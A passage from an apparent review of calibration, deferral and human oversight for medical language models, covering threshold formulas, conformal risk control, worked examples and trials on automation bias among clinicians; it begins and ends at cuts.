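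All these Brier scores are still worse than that of a constant prediction. CURA ranks patients by their risk of dying soon after discharge far better than a constant prediction could, so its risk estimates must be badly scaled. A likely cause is that the ordinary loss gives extra weight to the rarer outcome, which raises the predicted risk for everyone. Platt scaling might correct this, but Wang and colleagues compared CURA only with ordinary training and two methods that average several predictions.

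The study also measured false reassurance, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model had confidently classed as low-risk. CURA had the lowest rate for four of the five outcomes. But a prediction counted as confident only if the predicted risk was below about 1.3%, so a model that overstated everyone's risk would also do well. A test with a fixed workload is more convincing. When the model handled the patients it was most certain about and left the rest to doctors, CURA missed fewer deaths than the other methods at most workloads. All the notes came from one hospital, so the study doesn't show whether CURA would keep this advantage at others.

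### Penalising confident errors

Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, trained Mistral Nemo, an open model, to find listed facts in notes that medical students had written for an exam, such as whether a patient's symptoms had recently got worse. In the first phase, the model learned to copy the passages that experts had marked. In the second, the researchers added a penalty for confidence when the model had invented or missed a fact. They based confidence on token probabilities, adjusted for length, plus some random noise.

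Over five passes through 100 training notes in the second phase, F1 rose from 0.819 to 0.986, while average confidence stayed near 0.84. ECE therefore worsened from 0.060 to 0.147. The final ECE is almost exactly the gap between F1 and confidence (0.986 − 0.84 = 0.146), so the model had become underconfident. The Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036, mainly because the model made fewer errors.

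The form of the penalty may explain why confidence did not rise. It penalizes high confidence in wrong answers but doesn't reward higher confidence in right ones. The squared-error reward used in RLCR does both.

Abumelha and colleagues argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in medicine, which is reasonable if the alternative is missed errors. But if too many confidence scores are low, reviewers would check correct answers needlessly, though rescaling the scores could fix that. The researchers also report no calibration figures from before the second phase, so they can't show that the penalty prevented overconfidence.

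Ordinary training on the task removed most of the errors. The untrained model invented 3,081 facts on the larger test set. After the first phase alone, with 100 training notes, it invented 465. The best model, which used both phases and 700 notes, invented 311.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of these studies shows whether clinical fine-tuning needs a confidence target. To find out, researchers could take one open model that already follows instructions and train two copies on the same notes from one hospital, for the same number of steps. One copy would learn only the diagnosis, while the other would also learn a target confidence for each case, such as the share of repeated runs in which the original model was right. The researchers would then test the original model and both copies on notes from a hospital not used in training, before and after rescaling each model's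 confidence using a few hundred cases from that hospital.

If the ordinary copy were more overconfident than the original but rescaling removed the difference, medical content would do little lasting harm to calibration. If the copy trained with the confidence target kept a higher AUROC at the new hospital, the target would be worth the extra effort, because rescaling could not have produced that improvement.

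Parts of this experiment have already been done. Wang and colleagues compared training with and without uncertainty terms on the same notes, but at a single hospital. Zhou and colleagues tested their models at a second hospital, but with yes-or-no labels instead of probabilities. Somers and Kim gave two copies of one model the same questions under different training rules, but the questions were not clinical.

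## Deciding which cases go to a person

Omar and colleagues proposed human oversight for high-risk decisions, which requires a rule for choosing those decisions. Under one such rule, called deferral, the model answers every case and a program sends those whose answers score below a threshold to a clinician. The score can be the model's stated confidence, token probability, agreement among sampled answers, or the output of a probe. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* describes such an arrangement for GPT-4o, in which an expert reviews cases where the model is uncertain whether an older patient could stop taking a drug.

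With deferral, the clinician doesn't review every output and never sees most of the high-scoring answers. The hospital sets the threshold, and can change it without changing the model's behaviour, instead of relying on the model to decline. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical exam questions, adding an option to abstain to some versions and removing key facts from others. Even accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding the option generally raised their measured uncertainty far more than removing the facts did, although missing facts are the better reason for doubt.

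Two numbers describe a deferral rule. Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps. The other number is the error rate on those cases, which Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, call selective risk:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{cases kept}}{\text{all cases}},\qquad \text{error rate on kept cases}=\frac{\text{wrong answers kept}}{\text{cases kept}}$$

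The error rate on the cases a system keeps and the share of cases it keeps are informative only together, since a system can reach a very low error rate by keeping only a few easy cases. Hospitals also have to count referrals accurately. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) notes that a triage system can send a case to either urgent or standard review, and that counting urgent flags as automated work understates clinicians' workload.

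### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a review costs *c*, an uncaught error costs *L*, and the reviewer corrects a share *r* of the errors they see. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected costs are

$$\text{without review: }(1-p)L\qquad\qquad\text{with review: }c+(1-r)(1-p)L$$

Review pays when the second cost is lower, which means *c* < *r*(1 − *p*)*L*, or

$$p<1-\frac{c}{rL}$$

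With *c* = 1, *L* = 10 and *r* = 0.7, the threshold is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. Raising *L* to 100 raises the threshold to 0.986. If *L* stays at 10 but the reviewer catches only 35% of errors, the threshold falls to 0.71, because each review prevents fewer errors on average. Boie and colleagues also conclude that no single threshold is best everywhere, since a stricter one withholds more correct answers.

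The formula needs a calibrated *p*. If a model gives 95% confidence for every answer, no cases go to the clinician, even if only 70% of the answers are right. Recalibrating the confidence to 70% would send every case to the clinician, so the score must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, who trace the idea to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957, add a stage between the model and the person. A small model answers first. If its recalibrated confidence is too low, a larger model answers instead, and if the uncertainty is too high at either stage, the case goes to a human expert. The thresholds minimise

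$$P(\text{error on a kept case})+\lambda_c\times\text{computing cost}+\lambda_a\times P(\text{referral})$$

In tests on two general and two medical question sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, the cascade was usually more accurate than a single model and reduced costs. But the formula counts no errors on referred cases, so it in effect assumes that the expert is always right (*r* = 1). With a reviewer who makes mistakes, it would refer too many cases for a given *λ<sub>a</sub>*.

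### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 300 wrong. Like Model C in the earlier example, it gives 40% confidence on 400 cases and 90% on the other 600. The first group contains 240 of the errors and the second contains 60. With the threshold at 0.86, the 400 low-confidence cases go to a reviewer, who corrects 70% of their errors, or 168. That leaves 72 errors in the reviewed cases and 60 in the kept ones, for a total of 132. Coverage is 60%, and the error rate on kept cases is 10%.

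If the hospital picked 400 cases at random, they would contain about 120 errors. The reviewer would correct 84 of these, leaving 216 errors across all 1,000 cases. Reviewing every case would leave 90. The last column uses the same costs as before, 1 per review and 10 per remaining error.

| Rule | Cases reviewed | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 400 at random | 400 | 216 | 2,560 |
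| 400 with the lowest confidence | 400 | 132 | 1,720 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 90 | 1,900 |

Reviewing the first 400 cases corrects one error for every 2.4 cases read. Reviewing the other 600 would correct only 42 more, or one for every 14. That would be worthwhile if correcting an error were worth more than the effort of reviewing about 14 cases, which is plausible for many clinical decisions.

The example assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors at any workload and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If reading all 1,000 cases tired the reviewer so much that they caught 56% of errors instead of 70%, full review would leave 132 errors, the same number as selective review. If the reviewer wrongly changed 2% of the right answers they read, full review would add 14 errors and selective review only about three. The example also assumes that errors made with high confidence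 are as easy to spot as the others, which the next section examines.

### Sending guidance with the case

Ordinary deferral gives the clinician no help with the hardest cases. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) object to this in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, and warn that people may become anchored to any decision the machine does offer. They propose that the machine provide information to guide the expert, who then makes the decision.

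Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, combined guidance with deferral. Their system reads a radiology report and estimates the probability that a disorder is present. One estimate comes from the model's written answer, another from a probe, and a third is the average of the two. The uncertain cases are those with a probability *p* near 50%, so the system ranks them by

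$$\text{confidence}=2\,|p-0.5|$$

and refers those with the lowest values. Each referred case comes with a short note giving the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability. In an example from Strong and colleagues, the report describes a narrowed opening in the lower spine that is compressing a nerve root. The note gives this as the reason to diagnose foraminal stenosis. As the reason against, it points out that the report never names the condition at that level, and it puts the probability at 60%.

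About 95% of the labels in the team's spinal data were negative. This makes ordinary ECE misleading, because most predictions fall in the lowest bin and dominate the average. The team therefore changed the weight of each of the *M* bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{Imb}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[(1-\gamma)\frac{|B_m|}{n}+\frac{\gamma}{M}\right]\bigl|\text{mean prediction}_m-\text{observed rate}_m\bigr|$$

They set *γ* to 0.3 and used ten bins. Suppose 95% of cases fall in the lowest bin and are perfectly calibrated, while the rest are spread over the other nine bins with an error of 30 points in each. Ordinary ECE is 0.015, which looks excellent, but the new measure is 0.092. The real results were similar, with an ECE of 0.01 and an imbalanced ECE of 0.08 for the probe's estimate. The new measure is noisier, though. Only about 27 of the 540 test items would be positive, so some of the bins that gain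 weight can hold only a handful of cases.

In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 most uncertain items. Each participant answered first and saw the guidance only if the model disagreed. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model. They were more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

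These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that was told only that the model disagreed, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering the case rather than from the reasons in the note. Answering first also protected participants from anchoring, and a clinician who receives the note along with the case would lose that protection. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, the participant received no guidance and the mistake was not corrected.

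A follow-up, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), tested a program that chose among three options for each finding on a chest X-ray: an image classifier alone, radiologists alone, or radiologists who had seen the classifier's output. The data included real readings of 324 X-rays, pooled across radiologists. Each option was about 92% accurate when used for every case. By choosing among them, the program reached 97.5% accuracy while referring 38% of cases to radiologists. With only the first two options, accuracy stayed at 92.0%.

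The third option made a surprisingly large difference, given that its accuracy was about the same. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two-option version overfitted, but they did not test this. On two larger datasets, the two-option version raised accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0% and from 94.0% to 95.3%, and adding the third option helped further. But the effect of guidance on the radiologists in those datasets was simulated, so only the first dataset is a real test.

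### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

The cost formula finds the threshold with the lowest cost but does not limit the error rate. Conformal methods use marked cases, called the calibration set, to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on new cases below a chosen limit. These methods don't need a calibrated score, but if the score separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, the model will keep few cases.

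One version gives each case a set of possible answers. For each calibration case, one takes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, and finds the value that 90% of these scores do not exceed. If that value is 0.8, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. A patient with probabilities of 60% for appendicitis, 30% for gastroenteritis and 10% for a urinary infection gets a set of two. With a small correction for the size of the calibration set, the right answer will be in the set for at least 90% of new cases on average. (The literature also calls this percentage coverage, but here coverage means only the share of cases the model keeps.)

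*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) turns this into a deferral rule. If the set has exactly one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system sends the case to an expert, chosen based on which answers are in the set and which mistakes each expert tends to make.

The 90% applies to all the cases together and may not hold for those the model keeps. Suppose the right answer is missing from 100 of 1,000 sets, and the model keeps the 400 cases whose sets contain a single answer. If all 100 failures are among those 400, the error rate on kept cases is 25%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also points out that a set of answers is less useful when a system must either give one answer or abstain.

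Another version limits the error rate on kept cases directly. For each possible threshold, one counts the calibration cases the model would keep, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*. The true error rate could be higher than *k*/*n* by chance, so the method calculates an upper bound *U*, the error rate at which so few errors would be unlikely:

$$P\bigl(\text{at most } k \text{ errors in } n \text{ cases}\mid \text{error rate}=U\bigr)=\delta$$

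With *δ* = 0.05, ten errors in 200 kept cases give an observed rate of 5% and an upper bound *U* of about 8.3%. The hospital picks the threshold that keeps the most cases while *U* stays below the hospital's limit. If it tries many thresholds, it should use a smaller *δ*, because one of them could pass by luck.

Strict limits need a lot of data. Even if the model makes no errors, a limit of 10% requires 29 calibration cases, and a limit of 1% requires 299.

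### Tests on medical questions and records

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) applied such a bound to MedQA. Their system samples eight answers from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and looks up medical documents when the answers disagree. For questions on which all eight agreed from the start, the team scored how well the eight explanations supported one another and tested whether the agreement survived documents chosen to contradict it. With a limit of 15%, the system kept 55% of these unanimous answers, of which 9.0% were wrong.

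The gain is modest, since 13.4% of all unanimous answers were wrong. Out of 1,000 unanimous answers, the rule would refer about 450 to a clinician. Those 450 would include about 84 of the 134 wrong answers, while 450 chosen at random would include about 60.

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had models extract findings from 100 radiology reports and limited errors to 10% of the items kept. Meeting that limit required sending 59.3% of GPT-4.1's items to a person but only 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's, although the two models were about equally good at the task. Llama's confidence scores were better at separating correct items from incorrect ones.

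Neither model met the limit. GPT-4.1 got 12.4% of its kept items wrong, and Llama got 13.0% wrong. A likely reason is that Shrestha and Kim chose the threshold by the observed error rate on the calibration items, without an upper bound such as *U*. A threshold that barely meets the limit on the calibration items will often miss it on new ones.

Text longer than a single answer needs a rule that picks out which parts a person should check. *CARE* (2026) flags sentences in medical summaries that may be unsupported and points out content that may be missing, so a clinician can keep a draft that would otherwise be withheld because of one doubtful sentence. Short summaries of long documents still needed a lot of review.

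### What breaks the guarantee

A conformal guarantee holds only if the new cases and the calibration cases could have been drawn at random from the same pool. A change in the mix of patients is enough to break it. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read the first day's notes of intensive care patients with kidney failure and predict whether each would die in hospital. The conformal set contained the right answer for 90.4% of patients, just above the 90% target, but the figure was 99.7% for those who died and 81.1% for those who survived.

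The team had balanced the data so that half the patients in it had died. In the full group of 4,714 admissions, 19.3% died. With that mix, the same two rates would give 0.193 × 99.7% + 0.807 × 81.1%, or about 85%, which misses the target even though the model is unchanged.

Salem and colleagues measured this problem on general multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups shifted, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials with a single threshold. Separate thresholds for groups and subgroups removed the violations on one question set for two of the three models, but the share of cases the models kept fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Separate thresholds also require enough marked cases in each group.

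Moving a model to a new hospital can cause a much larger failure. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models, which were not language models, on records from a different population. The conformal set contained the right answer for 22% to 25% of patients, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave nearly every patient a set with one answer, so a rule that accepts single answers would have sent almost none of these cases to a person and been wrong in about three-quarters of those it accepted. The paper recommends tracking how often the set contains the right answer, because a sudden fall is a sign that the model is being used outside the population it was calibrated on.

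Updating the model also breaks the guarantee. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital that retrains its model every week and may release at most 5% faulty answers. A threshold calibrated on last week's model does not carry over to this week's. The paper's method instead keeps a running tally of evidence for each possible threshold, updates it after every live answer, and uses the most permissive threshold that the evidence supports. In the paper's comparison of ten methods, it was the only one that stayed within its error bound in every test without refusing to answer. But it needs an automatic check of each answer, such as a rule about doses or contraindications, and its guarantee does not cover errors the check cannot detect.

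The answers marked correct in a calibration set can also be wrong. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) explains that doctors often cannot establish a patient's condition without invasive or expensive tests, so these answers are usually expert opinions. The guarantee then limits the rate of disagreement with those experts, which may differ from the rate of misdiagnosis.

### Errors the model is confident about

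The main objection to deferral is that it never refers a confident error. In the 1,000-case example, no clinician saw the 60 errors that had a confidence of 90%. No threshold on agreement can catch an error that the model repeats in every answer, and Wang and colleagues show how common these self-consistent errors can be. Qwen3-8B's eight answers agreed from the start on 746 MedQA questions and were wrong on 100 of them. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

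A further check, such as having a second model read each answer, can find some of these errors. Wang and colleagues instead gave the same model documents containing arguments against its answer. The model changed wrong unanimous answers 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5% of the time.

Suppose a check on the 600 kept cases flagged 20% of the errors and 4% of the right answers. The reviewer would get about 34 more cases, 12 of them errors, and would correct about eight. This is efficient, since 34 cases chosen at random would include only three or four errors. But the reviewer would still not see 48 of the 60 confident errors.

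Under mandatory review, a hospital lists types of decision that a clinician must always check, however confident the model is, such as chemotherapy doses or sending a patient home from the emergency department. The cost formula leads to the same policy. If an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.9986. Showing that a model's answers are that reliable would take about 2,100 marked cases without a single error, so it is simpler to review every such decision.

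The type of decision can also predict where a model fails. Shrestha and Kim set a 5% error limit for facts that GPT-4.1 extracted from drug labels. Under that limit, no facts from the sections on adverse reactions had to be referred to a person, but 59.8% of those about drug interactions and all of those about use in children did. In the X-ray study by Sun and colleagues, a program given only the type of finding reached 97.5% accuracy, as high as any version that also used the image or the classifier's output.

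Reviewing cases by type takes up the reviewer's time, and most of the answers checked will be right. If 100 of the 600 kept cases were on the mandatory list and had the same 10% error rate as the rest, the reviewer would correct seven of the ten errors. The policy makes sense when those seven would have done far more harm than the average error.

In a random audit, a clinician checks a random sample of the answers that the model kept, to measure their error rate. If the true error rate is 10%, a sample of 200 would estimate it to within about four percentage points, provided the clinician catches every error. A clinician who catches only 70% of errors would report a rate of about 7%, so audits need more careful checking than routine review, ideally by two people.

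Without audits, a hospital learns whether the model was right only in the cases it refers. The cascade of Fanconi and van der Schaar, for example, adjusts its thresholds using experts' answers, which it receives only for referred cases. If the model started making more errors with high confidence, this feedback would not reveal them. Audits can catch such errors, and the hospital can use the audited cases to recalibrate the scores and reset the threshold when its patients or its model change.

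## Whether clinicians catch confident errors

Human oversight works only if the clinician notices the model's error, knows the right answer and has time to act on it. The 1,000-case example assumed that reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see. In experiments, physicians have often corrected a smaller share, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

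### Planted errors and false labels

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases.

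Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians with flawed advice must have scored about 62% on the other three, a drop of 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

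Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, that every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Both groups also used AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

A physician reading a written case can check the advice only against their own knowledge. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) also gave physicians evidence to check it against. They asked 105 physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system had labelled 30 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

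The labels were false. In both groups, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The drug's true effectiveness was the difference between these rates:

$$P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{drug})-P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{no drug})=0.70-0.20=0.50$$

A second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it.

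| Experiment | AI label | Patients given the drug | Judged effectiveness (0–100) | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that works | Highly sensitive | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug that works | Barely sensitive | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug that does nothing | Highly sensitive | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug that does nothing | Barely sensitive | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. This is partly because following a label hides the evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. But this does not fully explain the belief, because in the second experiment the average physician treated 11 of the "barely sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, saw similar recovery rates in both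 groups, and still rated an ineffective drug at 47 out of 100.

The task was artificial. The physicians had no patient histories and no warning that the labels might be wrong. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that people might weigh the outcomes more seriously if the system were described as experimental. But the physicians learned the outcome of every decision immediately, which rarely happens in a clinic. Their opinion of AI had no detectable effect on how often they gave the drug.

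Experienced reviewers catch more errors, but they still miss many. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

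Reviewers can also miss problems that the AI fails to flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high number of AI errors, but it is relevant to deferral because a system that flags only doubtful cases may lead clinicians to look less carefully at the rest.

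People also take bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without prior use of a chatbot. A program did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart, and the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, these results don't show whether they caught its errors, because a few copied mistakes would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

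### What readers infer from wording and length

Readers usually have to judge a chatbot's reliability from its text alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States general-knowledge and exam questions with explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and the researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores taken from the models' probabilities.

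People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' own confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so the explanations did not convey all the information the models had about likely errors. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The overestimate would probably be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, which meant including many hard ones, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Most participants also lacked the expertise to check the answers, so they resemble patients more than doctors.

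The gap narrowed when the explanation opened with wording that matched the model's internal confidence, such as an admission of doubt when the model gave its answer a low probability. This remedy is simple, but it depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. If the model is 95% confident in a wrong diagnosis, matched wording will make the mistake more persuasive.

*Relying on the Unreliable (2024)* measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by a particular phrase. They relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I am certain it's" 96%. They also relied 68% of the time on answers beginning "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular degree of confidence. Readers seem to take a plain statement as a fairly confident one. This makes the overstated tone of GPT-5's guideline advice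 more worrying, since a reader would have had little reason to suspect that some of the recommendations were weak.

A fluent explanation can have the same effect as confident wording. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave each person ten correct answers and two wrong ones. Some people saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

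When people saw GPT-4V's written explanation with the classifier's answer, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the classifier was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. When they saw only the answer, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6 points, respectively. GPT-4V described ambiguous skin features in a way that fitted the classifier's answer, though it seldom invented features. When the classifier mislabelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, the explanation therefore made a plausible case for that diagnosis.

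Whether such explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the answers are right. If the classifier is right with probability *a* and these effects stay the same at other levels of accuracy, the average change is

$$13.4a-21.1(1-a)$$

This is zero when *a* is about 0.61. At the experiment's accuracy of 83%, it is a gain of 7.6 points, close to the 7.7 Xu and colleagues measured. But with deferral, people get the cases in which the model is least likely to be right. At an accuracy of 40%, as in the low-confidence group in the 1,000-case example, the same formula gives a loss of 7.3 points. These figures come from laypeople and one task, but they are a good reason not to attach a persuasive argument for the model's answer to every referred case. Strong and colleagues tested guidance notes that gave both the best reason for the diagnosis and the best reason against it, and these look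 safer.

Medical knowledge protects people from a model's errors only if they have enough of it. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Students who read misleading explanations were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so they had picked up the model's poor calibration as well as its errors.

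### Do explanations help doctors find errors?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

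Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group. The gains from the other two formats, 5.0 and 2.5 points, were not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians identify its mistakes.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists who followed a right diagnosis |
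|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 25.0–30.6% | 81.2–90.1% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 63.3–80.0% | 75.0–87.7% |
| Step by step | 80% | 30.4% | 90.8–94.0% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When the first entry in a list of alternatives was wrong, radiologists still followed it most of the time, even though a list ought to keep a doctor's mind open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

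The table gives less support to the claim about step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the diagnosis alone. The advantage of the step-by-step format seems to come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned this way, and from radiologists accepting its right answers more often. A regression that adjusted for the correctness of the output still favoured the step-by-step format. But when the team looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the format made no significant difference. The model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so these comparisons are based on very little data.

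Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. A doctor can still check the explanation against the patient's notes and notice that a symptom doesn't fit. In the dermatology experiments, Xu and colleagues found some benefit of this kind among 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Without AI, the physicians' confidence was barely correlated with their accuracy (0.08). With written explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49, although the explanations raised accuracy less than the other formats did.

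In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, Xu gives a reason for the contrast between clinicians and laypeople. Experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

### Showing how reliable the model is

A hospital can also tell clinicians how far to trust an answer. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) had 272 people make decisions with an AI system after learning about its performance in one of five ways. Telling people the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing them how it had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the system was confident but wrong.

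An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, like Model B's constant 70%, so it can't help a doctor decide which answers to question. The model's accuracy on past cases similar to the current one is more useful because it varies from patient to patient. If the model has been right for 60% of past patients with the same kind of rash, the doctor has a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

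Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT-5.1. Its recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

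The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The study by Gurney and colleagues suggests the rating for each case did.

The traffic light may work less well in practice than it did on the planted errors. The researchers inserted these mistakes themselves, so there was no particular reason for other models to make them too. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green. A green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light, since it gives the doctor one more reason to accept the answer. Testing this would require cases that ChatGPT gets wrong on its own.

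### Who should answer first

Doctors who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's can compare the two. Xu and colleagues tested both orders with primary care physicians and recommend that doctors answer first. The share of physicians they classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when physicians saw the AI's answer and a written explanation first than when they answered first.

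The measure of deference is rough. A physician counted as deferential if the AI had also got right every case the physician got right. The photographs were so hard that physicians without help named the correct condition first only 11.5% of the time. A physician who ignored the AI would still have failed on two cases in a row about 78% of the time, and so would usually have counted as deferential. The low starting accuracy also weakens the study's most reassuring result, that wrong AI advice barely lowered physicians' accuracy, because 11.5% cannot fall far. But medical students deferred more than physicians on the same task, so expertise probably offered some protection.

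Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reached a different result about the order in which the clinician and the AI give their analyses. Seventy American clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the clinician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first.

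| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician with ordinary references | 75% |
| Clinician first, then the AI | 82% |
| AI first, then the clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

The two studies are compatible. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in their cases, and the AI scored 87% on them, so being drawn towards its answers was mostly an advantage. Answering first protects clinicians in the minority of cases where the model is wrong, but it is a disadvantage in the others if they then stick to their own mistakes. A hospital could ask for the clinician's judgement first on referred cases, where errors are common, and show the model's answer from the start on cases where it has proved reliable.

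### When the model is better than its reviewer

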